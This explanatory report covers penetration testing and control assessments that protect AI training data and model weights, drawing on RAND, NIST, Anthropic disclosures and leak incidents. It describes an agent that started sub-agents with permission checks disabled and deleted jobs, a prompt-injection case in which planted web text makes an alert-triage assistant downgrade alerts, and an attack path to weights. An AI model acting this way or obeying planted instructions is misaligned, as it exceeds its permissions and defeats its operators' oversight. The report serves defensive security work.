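# Penetration Testing and Other Tests of the Security Controls That Protect AI Training Data and Models

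## What is being protected and what a test must show

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to learn which weaknesses a real attacker could use and how far the attacker could get with them. Banks, governments and software companies have relied on it for decades. Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use it too, alongside audits, staged break-ins and statistical tests on the models, to check the security controls around their training data and models. A security control is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure, such as an approval rule, encryption, a cap on network traffic or an alarm.

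### The assets

Training data is the collection of text, images or other records from which a model learns. Some of it, such as medical records, is secret and must not leak. All of it also needs integrity, because an attacker who can add or change records may alter how the finished model behaves, an attack called data poisoning. Securing the data store is not enough to keep secret data from leaking. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) reason in *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from the US research organisation MITRE, that once exposure to sensitive information has changed a model, its operator must assume that the model contains that information. The operator then has to guard the model as closely as the records, because someone might extract the records from it with the right queries.

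The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorise the model's architecture. Design know-how can also leak through a conversation or a glimpsed screen, so RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats it as a separate asset with its own scale of protection.

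Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to the other assets. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several of Anthropic's AI models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. They had access to one of the models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They could use the model without ever accessing its weights, which is why the interface through which people query a model also counts as an asset. With enough queries, an attacker can also make an approximate copy of a model. RAND's list of routes to theft includes model extraction, which recovers a model's parameters or abilities from its answers, and distillation, which trains another model on those answers.

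### Ten controls on model weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls that protect the weights of the company's more capable models. They are concrete examples of what a tester faces.

- **Egress bandwidth limits** cap how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that copying the weights takes longer and is easier to notice.
- **Two-party approval** requires a second employee to agree to each request for access to the weights, so that one compromised person or account is not enough.
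- **Binary allowlisting** lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices and so blocks malware, however it arrives.
- **Hardware security keys** are physical login tokens tied to the genuine site, which stops fake login pages from harvesting usable credentials.
- **Device authorisation** keeps any computer that Anthropic does not manage from logging in to systems that contain weights.
- **Cloud storage restrictions** prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.
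- **Short privileged sessions** force powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session.
- **Network segmentation** separates systems of different sensitivity, so that an intruder in a lesser system cannot easily move on to a more important one.
- **Centralised monitoring** collects logs in one place and searches them automatically for suspicious patterns.
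- **Network source policies** reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even when the request carries valid credentials.

Four of the ten (security keys, device authorisation, short sessions and source policies) deal with stolen credentials. Bandwidth limits and storage restrictions target the last step of a theft, moving the files out. The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on where it is set. For example, moving two terabytes takes under six hours at 100 megabytes a second and 23 days at one megabyte a second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about this kind of control. Some called it an extremely useful barrier with little disruption to legitimate work, and others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive.

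### Three questions about a control

A control can fail in its design, in its operation or against an attacker, and each kind of failure calls for a different test. For two-party approval, a design reviewer checks whether the rule covers every route to the weights, including backups and research copies. An assessor checks whether the rule is followed by selecting actual access requests and looking for the second approval. Whether the rule stops a capable attacker also depends on factors such as how carefully the second employee reads the request and whether an intruder can reach the files without making one.

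Anthropic's own disclosures include a case of each failure. In one, an employee's AI use fell outside both logging and automated monitoring, according to ai.rud.is. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. The gap in monitoring coverage was a design fault.

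The failure in operation lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the transcripts Anthropic had kept found no evidence of concerning misuse. Reading the policy would not have revealed the fault, but testing the running system in May 2025 could have revealed it immediately.

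The third case is an approval rule that runs every day but gives little protection. When Anthropic's coding agent proposes a command that is not on a user's approved list, the software usually shows it to the user before running it. Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. People probably stop reading closely because almost every command is harmless.

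### Attackers and security levels

The third question can be answered only if "capable attacker" is defined specifically. RAND's 2024 framework provides a vocabulary for this. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance towards the model weights. These fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (such as bribery or planting a job candidate). The researchers found evidence that most of the vectors had been used in real attacks.

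The experts then rated how feasible each attack vector is for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably withstand its attacks. The framework generally places a protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and higher levels require more testing.

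| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Resources of one operation | Testing added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | External reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; an elite external red team with access to design and code |
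| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Manual and automated attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | The top such institutions, highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but work toward it has begun. In an October 2026 update to its security roadmap, Anthropic reported prototyping its main workflows under extreme security practices to measure how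 much those practices reduce productivity. The prototypes did not include equally strict physical security.

What a test result shows depends on which attacker the test imitates. The experts rated eight of the 38 vectors as probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a test that imitates a criminal gang will not try those eight. The February report excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights. A tester who stole the weights while playing an outside criminal would therefore refute Anthropic's claim, but one who did so while playing a sophisticated insider would not.

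### Types of test

Five activities often go by the name of security testing, and they answer different questions.

| Test | What testers do | What a finding establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control assessment | Examine documents, interview staff and test controls against a specification | A control is missing or does not operate as specified | Whether an attacker can get around controls that pass |
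| Vulnerability scan | Run automated tools that look for known flaws and faulty settings | A possible weakness | Whether anyone can exploit it, and with what result |
| Penetration test | Try to break into an agreed set of systems | An attacker can exploit the weakness, with a demonstrated result | Routes outside the agreed scope |
| Red-team exercise | Pursue a goal, such as reaching the weights, against working defenders | A whole attack path works, and defenders did or did not notice | Other paths, and stronger attackers |
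| Bug bounty | Pay outsiders for each valid weakness they report | A specific weakness that an outsider could find | Systems that outsiders cannot reach |

An attack path is a chain of steps an attacker could take from a starting position to a protected asset. An outdated program on a machine that no attacker can reach may matter less than a minor misconfiguration that completes a path to the weights. Before a penetration test or red-team exercise, the owner and the testers sign rules of engagement that set what the testers may touch, how, when, and when they must stop. A scan needs far less preparation but provides weaker evidence.

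"AI red teaming" usually means trying to make a model produce harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon, often with jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. Developers also run bug bounties for jailbreaks, so it is easy to confuse this work with testing the security controls that protect the model. How reliably a model refuses harmful requests doesn't show how well it is protected, or vice versa. For example, a model can refuse every harmful request while its weights sit in an unprotected storage bucket.

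### Breaking in or steering the model

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that penetration testing itself should cover some failures of behaviour. A penetration test usually counts as successful when the tester compromises a resource, for example by reading a restricted file, gaining an administrator's rights or disrupting a service. Their example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for human analysts. An attacker with no login plants text on a web page that the assistant later retrieves. If the assistant treats the text as an instruction, it may downgrade a serious alert, and no analyst sees it. The system has then failed at its purpose, although the attacker has not stolen a password or altered a server. They would count this as penetration, defined as a feasible way of inducing model-driven behaviour that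 defeats an operational objective, under a stated threat model (an account of who the attacker is and what they can do).

The definition covers a factual error or a strange answer only if an attacker with realistic access caused it and it defeated an objective that the testers had fixed beforehand. Because a model may respond differently to the same input, the evidence may be a success rate over repeated trials, compared with a run without the planted text. The testers must record the model version, the settings and the tools the model could use. The authorisation must also state which prompts, documents or fake tickets the testers may plant.

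The paper offers a conceptual argument and a constructed example but no trial on a working system. It also leaves open how often an induced failure must occur before it counts, so two testers could disagree about the same transcripts, which rarely happens with a stolen file. For weights and training data, the older criterion already covers most of what matters, since theft and tampering are compromises of a resource. The wider criterion is worth adding where a model has permissions of its own. If an agent with permission to read the weight store obeys a planted instruction to copy a weight file elsewhere, it leaks the weights through valid access, and a test limited to stolen accounts and software flaws would miss the leak.

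### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, since the tester can show the steps and the owner can repeat them. A failed attack can't prove that there is no way in, because a path nobody tried might still work. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list "no observed penetration" as a possible outcome, but limit it to the scenarios tested under the stated assumptions.

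When an attack works only some of the time, a test in which it never succeeds can be weak evidence of security. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of seeing no success. Ruling out a success rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 failures in a row, and even then the bound applies only to that attack under those conditions. Real attackers change their method after each failure, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should withstand.

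Testers are also limited to the methods they know. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted reported that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never became public, so testers who model an exercise on published incidents will underestimate such opponents. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected server, testers could spend a month failing to break into the main store and learn nothing about that copy.

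A failed attack is informative when the testers' report states who attempted it, what access they started with, how long they had and which systems they attacked. If a skilled team with the design documents spends three months inside the network and does not reach the weights, that is real evidence of how attackers with similar means would fare. The evidence becomes less useful over time, however, as new systems are added. Anthropic's August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, lists as one reason to expect protection to get harder that new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies. The testers could not have attacked capacity that did not exist during their test.

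## Control assessments: checking that safeguards exist and operate

A control assessment gathers evidence on whether a rule, such as two-person approval for access to weights, works in the running system. US federal agencies use procedures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Special Publication (SP) 800-53 lists security controls, and a companion volume, SP 800-53A, explains how to check them. NIST updated both in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). Assessments are meant to find out how far controls are in place, work as intended and achieve their purpose. NIST reminded readers that they are "not about checklists" when it announced the draft of the current revision of SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021).

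### Two-person approval, step by step

NIST calls two-person approval dual authorization. The draft of *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) gives a procedure for checking it. Pillitteri and Ross (2026) finalised the draft in May 2026. The procedure is written for contractors that hold sensitive government information, but it comes from SP 800-53A and suits a weight store equally well. The draft requires the assessor to determine whether the organisation has defined which actions need two approvals, and whether the system enforces the rule for those actions.

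Suppose a developer applies the two-person rule to weights in cloud storage. The assessor first checks which actions the rule covers. The list may include downloading a weight file but leave out restoring a backup, copying a disk that holds the file, giving a new service account permission to read the store, or switching off the approval rule. Anyone who can do one of these things alone can reach the weights without a second person.

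The assessor then gathers evidence with three methods, which NIST calls examine, interview and test. Examining means studying documents, settings and records, in this case the access policy, the approval system's design and current configuration, and the list of people who hold permissions. The assessor also checks past access grants to confirm that the requester was not the approver and that each approval came before the access. Examination shows what the organisation intended and recorded, but it can't reveal access that left no record, and an approval on a ticket does not prove that the system would have refused access without it.

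Interviews reveal practices that nobody wrote down. Ross and Pillitteri suggest talking to administrators, system developers and the people responsible for enforcing access. Useful questions include what happens when no approver is awake, who can suspend the rule, and what an approver reads before agreeing. Two more topics come from NIST's notes on the control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Two employees might collude, so an organisation should consider rotating the approvers, and a second approval may be too slow in an emergency that threatens public safety. An emergency route around the rule therefore probably exists, and the assessor should ask who has used it. Interviewees can be wrong, or describe the procedure they were taught rather than the one they follow, so their answers mostly serve as leads to check with the other two methods.

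Testing means operating the control under chosen conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. The assessor can substitute a harmless file for real weights and submit three requests for it: one that nobody approves, one that the requester approves from a second account, and one that changes after approval. The system should refuse all three. If it releases the file, the assessor has direct proof of a fault that a review of well-kept paperwork could have missed. A pass covers only the conditions tried, and it doesn't show whether a human approver would notice a plausible but illegitimate request.

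The assessor records each determination as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri use the second result both for possible faults and for cases where the assessor could not get enough information. If three months of a year's approval records are missing, the assessor should not record "satisfied" based on the other nine.

### Mapping who can reach the weights

The approval rule protects only the routes it covers, so the assessor needs a list of every identity that can reach the asset. Many of these identities are non-human, because training jobs, backup programs, monitoring tools and AI agents log in with their own accounts or keys. For non-human identities, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) suggests establishing which ones exist, who owns them and what they can access.

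The assessor can build the map by starting at the weight file and working outwards. They list the accounts that can read it, then the accounts that can grant that permission, then whoever can reset the passwords or replace the keys of either group. For a dataset, the map must also show who can write to it, because someone who can only add records can still poison the data. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, have the assessor compare a system-generated list of privileged accounts with the list of administrators. An account that nobody on the staff list can explain is a finding. The assessor also checks that the organisation has set a period after which it disables inactive accounts.

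*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October 2026 incident in which an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter internal test workspaces at Comet, the company behind the AI evaluation platform Opik. The account had no administrator rights and no access to customers' workspaces, but the intruder still obtained 29 keys through a flaw in Opik's AI provider settings. The account would have looked harmless on a map of recorded permissions, which is a good reason to disable unused accounts whatever their permissions and to test what an ordinary account can reach.

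### Scanning settings and searching for leaked keys

Configuration scanners are programs that read the settings of servers, networks and cloud accounts and compare them with an approved baseline. A scanner can report a storage bucket open to the internet, a disabled log or a login session longer than the permitted hour. It can check every connected machine each day, which no human assessor could do. But it applies only the rules someone has written, and only to the accounts someone has connected. *SAFE-AI*, the MITRE security framework (Kressel et al.), adds that AI systems often combine several components with separate configuration requirements, so a fault can arise from how they interact. Scanning each component separately can therefore miss a vulnerability in the combined system.

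Leaked credentials, also known as secrets, need a different search because a key may be exposed outside the system it opens. Developers sometimes paste a key into code and publish it by mistake. Scanners look for text that matches known key formats, and some then check whether the key still works.

In November 2025 the security company Wiz published a search of this kind covering the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except for the few with no presence on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65 per cent of the companies searched had at least one verified leak. The search covered the companies' current public code, old versions, deleted copies, automated build logs and employees' personal projects. One token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys, belonging to employees of the same company, exposed the training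 data of many private models. Wiz sells security products, and the 65 per cent figure counts a company with one minor key the same as a company with a serious leak. Even so, those two cases show that a leaked key can give access to the assets the approval rule is meant to protect.

A small public presence did not prevent leaks. One company with a verified leak had no public code repositories and 14 members in its GitHub organisation, while another with 60 repositories and 28 members had no leak that Wiz could find. When Wiz reported leaks, almost half of its disclosures either never reached the company or got no reply.

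Searches of code miss secrets held elsewhere. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection tools, reports that about 28 per cent of incidents begin entirely outside code repositories, in places such as chat messages and work tickets. Applications can also leak data while they run. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI applications on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Replicate, identified 138 applications that recorded sensitive credentials in their logs and 62 that recorded personal medical data.

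The owner of a leaked key has to revoke it, because copies may survive in older versions even after the file that contains it is deleted. Many owners don't do this. GitGuardian retested keys that had been valid in 2022 and found in January 2026 that more than 64 per cent still worked. It also warns against ranking leaks only by whether a scanner can confirm that the key works, because that approach misses 46 per cent of critical secrets.

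One stolen key can be expensive. Attackers stole a key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used about $600,000 of AI credits, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). A leaked credential can also expose others. At the cloud company Together AI, an AI coding agent published a credential in a public repository. An outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts, then tried secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* (2026).

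### What a clean sample proves

Assessors rarely read every past access grant. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which dates from an older revision of the catalogue, describes three levels of coverage. A basic sample is representative, a focused sample adds items of particular importance, and a comprehensive sample is "sufficiently large". NIST gives no sample sizes for these levels, so the assessor has to work out what conclusions a given sample can support.

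In one example, an assessor draws 25 grants at random and finds that each has a valid second approval. If the true share of faulty grants is p, the chance of drawing 25 good ones is (1 − p)^25. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, as many as one grant in nine could still be faulty. Larger samples lower this limit slowly. The last column of the table gives the chance that a sample includes the only faulty grant among 5,000.

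| Grants checked, all valid | Highest true failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of having drawn the one faulty grant in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 11% | 0.5% |
| 59 | about 5% | 1.2% |
| 299 | about 1% | 6% |

The last column matters more for security, because an intruder who is already inside the network will look for an account that someone exempted from the rule during an outage rather than pick one at random, and one such account is enough. An auditor concerned with general diligence could reasonably be satisfied with a failure rate of one in 5,000, which would be excellent in most office procedures. To have a 95 per cent chance of including the one faulty grant in the sample, the assessor would have to check 4,750 of the 5,000.

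It is usually easier to have a program check every recorded read of a weight file for a matching approval than to check a sample. Any read without an approval is a finding. It is important to start from the reads, because approval records include only people who used the approval system. The comparison also depends on complete logs. When Anthropic's safety classifiers were off for its feedback vendors, the same setting also stopped the record of what they would have flagged, so an assessor could have compared all the surviving records correctly and found nothing.

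Where a full comparison is impossible, the assessor can choose cases by risk, such as emergency access, access that administrators granted themselves, contractors' accounts and changes made during outages. Such a sample cannot be used to estimate the overall failure rate, but it is much more likely than a random one to include the exception an attacker would use.

### Which controls to assess

NIST wrote its catalogue for information systems in general and is now preparing overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in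 place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers the same five use cases: using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

The overlays are still at an early stage. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for predictive AI that uses maintenance forecasts and job applicant screening as its examples. It planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and final versions of the whole series in 2027, if resources allow. The project page, updated in October, lists no draft later than the outline. The volume for AI developers, which is the most relevant to weights, is due to be released fourth. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes this volume as a way to link the catalogue's controls to existing NIST guidance on protecting critical model files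 and managing misuse.

The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. It would add or adapt others, including penetration testing and the prevention of data theft across the network boundary. Two-person approval is in neither the moderate set nor the outline's proposed list, which NIST describes as incomplete. A developer with weights worth stealing has to add that control itself, because an assessor who relied on the two lists would not check the approval rule on the weights.

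*SAFE-AI* instead starts from threats. Kressel and colleagues published it in April 2025 because NIST had not yet issued such guidance. They divide a system into environment, AI platform, models and data, and assign controls to each part for each threat. For model theft, they include access enforcement for all four parts and separation of duties for the model itself. They identify 100 controls that AI may affect and provide interview questions for assessors. They also record the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For example, they note that access controls against model loss do not address the risk from insiders who already have access.

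Responsibility for a control is harder to assign in cloud services, because the provider may operate one part of the control and the customer another. Kressel and colleagues have the assessor establish which party is responsible for each part. Otherwise, the provider and the customer may each assume that the other is checking who can read the model's weights.

### What a certificate attests

Customers and regulators rarely see an assessor's evidence and more often see a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. SOC 2 is a reporting scheme of the American accountancy profession, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI.

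| Document | What the outside auditor attests | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The controls the company describes are suitably designed | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls are suitably designed and also operated effectively | A past period, often three to twelve months |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The organisation runs a security management system that meets the standard | Usually three years, with annual surveillance audits |
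| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation runs an AI management system that meets the standard | Usually three years, with annual surveillance audits |

A Type 2 report is the most informative of these about a particular control because it describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. An ISO certificate is a short statement with a scope. Under both schemes, the company has considerable influence over the scope, so an auditor might examine the service that customers use but not the research cluster where staff train new models and store their weights. Readers should therefore check first whether a report covers the weight store, and then whether the auditor tested two-person approval.

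None of the four documents assigns a RAND security level or states which attackers the company could withstand. Ross and Pillitteri say their own assessments support a claim of "compliance" with a set of requirements, and these four documents also support only that kind of claim. Type 2 auditors also commonly test samples, so a report with no exceptions can be based on a sample of 25 grants, as in the calculation above.

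## Penetration tests of the systems that store data and weights

An approval rule can pass an assessment while another route to the weights stays open. Penetration testers look for such routes by attacking the system. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by NIST as SP 800-115, sets out a procedure for this. Allahbakhsh and colleagues still treat the guide as established practice in 2026, although parts of it are dated, such as its explanation of how to find forgotten modems by dialling thousands of phone numbers. It divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers move back and forth between discovery and attack, because each successful attack shows them more of the network, and they report throughout.

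### Planning

The developer and the testers first agree on a threat model. For example, if the developer worries that someone will trick a contractor into giving up a password, the testers start with a contractor's account and try to reach the weights of an unreleased model. In this insider scenario, they get the access and information that a real contractor would have. In an outsider scenario, they get little more than a range of network addresses and must find the rest in public sources. Scarfone and colleagues advise running the outsider test first if the same team does both, because the insider test gives the testers information that an outsider wouldn't have.

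The scope lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. If another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing. This matters for AI developers because many train on rented computers. The testers should check that every public IP address on the list belongs to the client, since one wrong digit could lead them to attack someone else's system.

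The rules of engagement authorise actions that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into an account. For the contractor test, they might say that the testers:

- start with one contractor account on a named server, with its usual permissions
- may use any password or key they find, but may create files only in agreed folders
- must not open or copy real weights, training records or customer conversations, or interrupt a training run
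- work from two listed network addresses, so that staff can tell their traffic from a real attack
- report a serious weakness the same day
- stop work on the affected systems and call a named person if they find traces of a real intruder
- encrypt their notes and destroy them by an agreed date.

The leader of the test team and a senior manager at the developer sign the rules of engagement. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend involving lawyers in any intrusive test.

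Planners must also decide whether to attack the real system or a copy. A copy with made-up records is safer if the test could expose personal data, but copies usually differ from the original, so testers can miss weaknesses. The difference is likely to be large for a weight store, because few developers can spare a second training cluster and a fresh copy would lack the exceptions and forgotten permissions that have built up in the real one. It is usually better to attack the real weight store and give the testers a harmless file as their target.

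### Discovery and attack

During discovery, the testers first use the contractor's account to list the machines they can reach, the services that run on them and the files the account can open. They then compare what they found with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. A scanner does the comparison much faster, but people sometimes notice new or obscure weaknesses that a scanner misses.

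In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they have found. One success rarely gives them everything they want. It may only reveal another server or give them slightly more powerful permissions, so they return to discovery from there. In most penetration tests, the testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one.

The testers have to prove, without taking the weights, that they could have taken them. Before the test, the developer can place a file containing a random string next to the weights. A tester who can report the string has read the file. The file needs the same permissions and encryption as the weights, because otherwise reading it doesn't show that the tester could have read the weights. To prove that they could tamper with training data, the testers can add a labelled file to a folder that no training job reads but that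 has the same permissions as the real records.

Reading a marker doesn't test the controls on moving large files out. To test those controls, the testers can generate a file of random data as large as the weights and start sending it to a server they control. They can stop once they have measured the transfer speed, and then calculate how long a real theft would take.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers log every action with the time, the tester's name, the machines involved, the tool and the command. The log helps the developer tell the testers' actions from those of a real intruder. If a server fails during the test, the log can also show whether the testers caused it.

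### Reporting

According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a strong finding describes the vulnerable condition, the abilities an attacker needs, the steps of the attack, the state of the system afterwards and the conditions under which the attack works. The developer can use this information to repeat the attack after the repair and see whether it still succeeds.

The testers also look for the cause of each finding. Someone may have left a key in a shared file because they didn't know the policy, or because the company had no convenient way to issue temporary keys. Training would help in the first case but probably not in the second. The finished report would help an attacker, so the company should encrypt it and limit who can read it.

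### How much to tell the testers

Security professionals speak of black-box, white-box and grey-box tests. Scarfone and colleagues use these terms for software testing, where white-box testers read the source code, black-box testers have only the running program, and grey-box testers combine the two approaches. Many testers also use the terms for tests of whole networks, where black-box testers have no inside knowledge, white-box testers have full knowledge, and grey-box testers have partial knowledge.

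Testers with no inside knowledge see the company as an outsider does, and they may discover a server missing from the design documents. But they can spend most of a short engagement learning facts that an employee could have told them in an hour.

Testers with full knowledge receive the design documents, code, settings and a list of who can access the weights, so they can go straight to the weak points. Scarfone and colleagues judge white-box techniques more efficient and cost-effective for finding defects in custom software. But reading code does not reveal faults that arise between components or during installation, and documents can be out of date. Testers with partial knowledge, such as a network diagram but no code, spend less time exploring than testers with none, but they still have to check the system itself.

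A developer can decide separately how much testers know and how much access they start with. For example, it can give them every design document but only a contractor's login. This combination is probably best for an AI developer short of time, because the documents give testers information that a patient attacker could spend months learning. The developer learns less about how hard an attack route is to discover, but it shouldn't rely on that difficulty anyway, since a former employee may already know the route. The testers should also reserve a day or two for an outside scan to find systems that the documents leave out.

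Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers under controlled terms. This is their answer to the objection that a developer's designs are too sensitive to share. Sharing still carries risk, and Scarfone and colleagues advise checking the backgrounds and experience of outside testers before giving them access.

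### What to attack at an AI developer

AI systems run on ordinary servers, accounts and networks, so a lot of the penetration testing is the same as at any software company. The table lists the targets that are particularly important for training data and weights.

| Target | Question for the testers |
|---|---|
| Data stores: databases and storage buckets that hold training records | Can an account that has no need for the records read, change or add to them? |
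| Notebooks: documents in which researchers write and run code | Do saved notebooks contain keys, and what can the notebook server reach? |
| Training clusters: groups of computers that train models | Can someone who may run one job read or change another team's job? |
| Model registries: catalogues from which people and programs fetch models | Can someone without permission download a model, or replace it with another? |
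| Pipelines that load model files | Can a file from an untrusted source run code, and with whose permissions? |
| Service accounts: accounts used by programs | Does the account have more access than its task needs, and does its key work from anywhere? |
| Suppliers, such as labelling firms and hosting companies | What could an intruder at the supplier reach, and does that access end with the contract? |

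A model file consists mostly of numbers, but some formats can also contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Researchers often download models from public sites, so a pipeline with access to internal data may open a stranger's file. Testers can check for this risk with a harmless file whose code only writes a line to a log. If the line appears, an attacker could have run harmful code the same way.

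Suppliers are difficult to test because the developer can't authorise an attack on another company. Testers can instead start with a supplier's access, as if an attacker had already broken into the supplier. On a rented cluster, checking whether one customer can break into another's work requires separate tests and the provider's agreement.

### An attack path from a notebook to the weights

In the following invented example, the testers start with a contractor's account on a notebook server and reach a marker file in the bucket that holds the weights. The faults in the last column are all ordinary.

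| Step | What the testers do | Control that should have stopped them | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a key that a former employee saved in a shared notebook | Searches for leaked keys, and keys that expire | The search covered code repositories but not notebooks |
| 2 | Use the key to log in as the service account that prepares data | Network source policy | The policy accepted the whole research network |
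| 3 | Put a harmless model file in a folder that the training cluster reads | Permissions limited to what each account needs | The account could write to every shared folder |
| 4 | Wait for the cluster to open the file, which runs their code | A ban on file formats that can run code | The ban applied only to downloads from the internet |
| 5 | Read the marker file, using the cluster's own permissions | Two-party approval, and a separate account for each job | The rule covered only people, and one account served every job |

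The testers then send out a large file of random numbers. The bandwidth limit holds them to one megabyte a second, so this control works. At that rate, defenders would have about three weeks to notice a real theft. A red-team exercise would test whether they would notice it.

Someone who found these faults one at a time would probably rate most of them as minor, but together they let the testers get around the approval rule without making a request. An assessor who sampled past approvals would have found nothing wrong, because the cluster's account never needed approval.

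Repairing any one of the five steps would block this path. Deleting the old key is quickest but achieves the least, because another intruder could get into the shared folders with a different account. The developer should repair the fifth step first, by giving each job its own account with access only to its own files. An intruder who took over one job then could not read every model, however they got in. The developer should still repair the other steps, since a later mistake could undo the fifth repair.

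The failures of the five controls were not independent. Steps 2 to 5 all stem from an assumption that anything inside the research network could be trusted, and one bad assumption can disable several controls at once. If each control failed independently one time in five, all five would fail together in only 0.03 per cent of cases (0.2^5).

### Exposed storage in published cases

Intruders can sometimes reach sensitive data in very few steps. In January 2025 Wiz, working on its own initiative, examined the public systems of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It found about 30 internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, but within minutes it found a database that anyone could open and control without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text and secret keys. DeepSeek promptly closed access to the database after Wiz reported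 the problem. Fortune (2025) covered the case on 31 January.

The cause was a database that was exposed to the internet and did not require a login. The immediate fix was to close off access. A company in this position would also need to replace every key in the logs, because someone else might have copied them earlier. Wiz listed the tables and looked at the logs but ran no queries more intrusive than these, so it did not test its suggestion that an attacker might also have taken passwords and files from the server, depending on the server's settings. Wiz did not report finding any weights.

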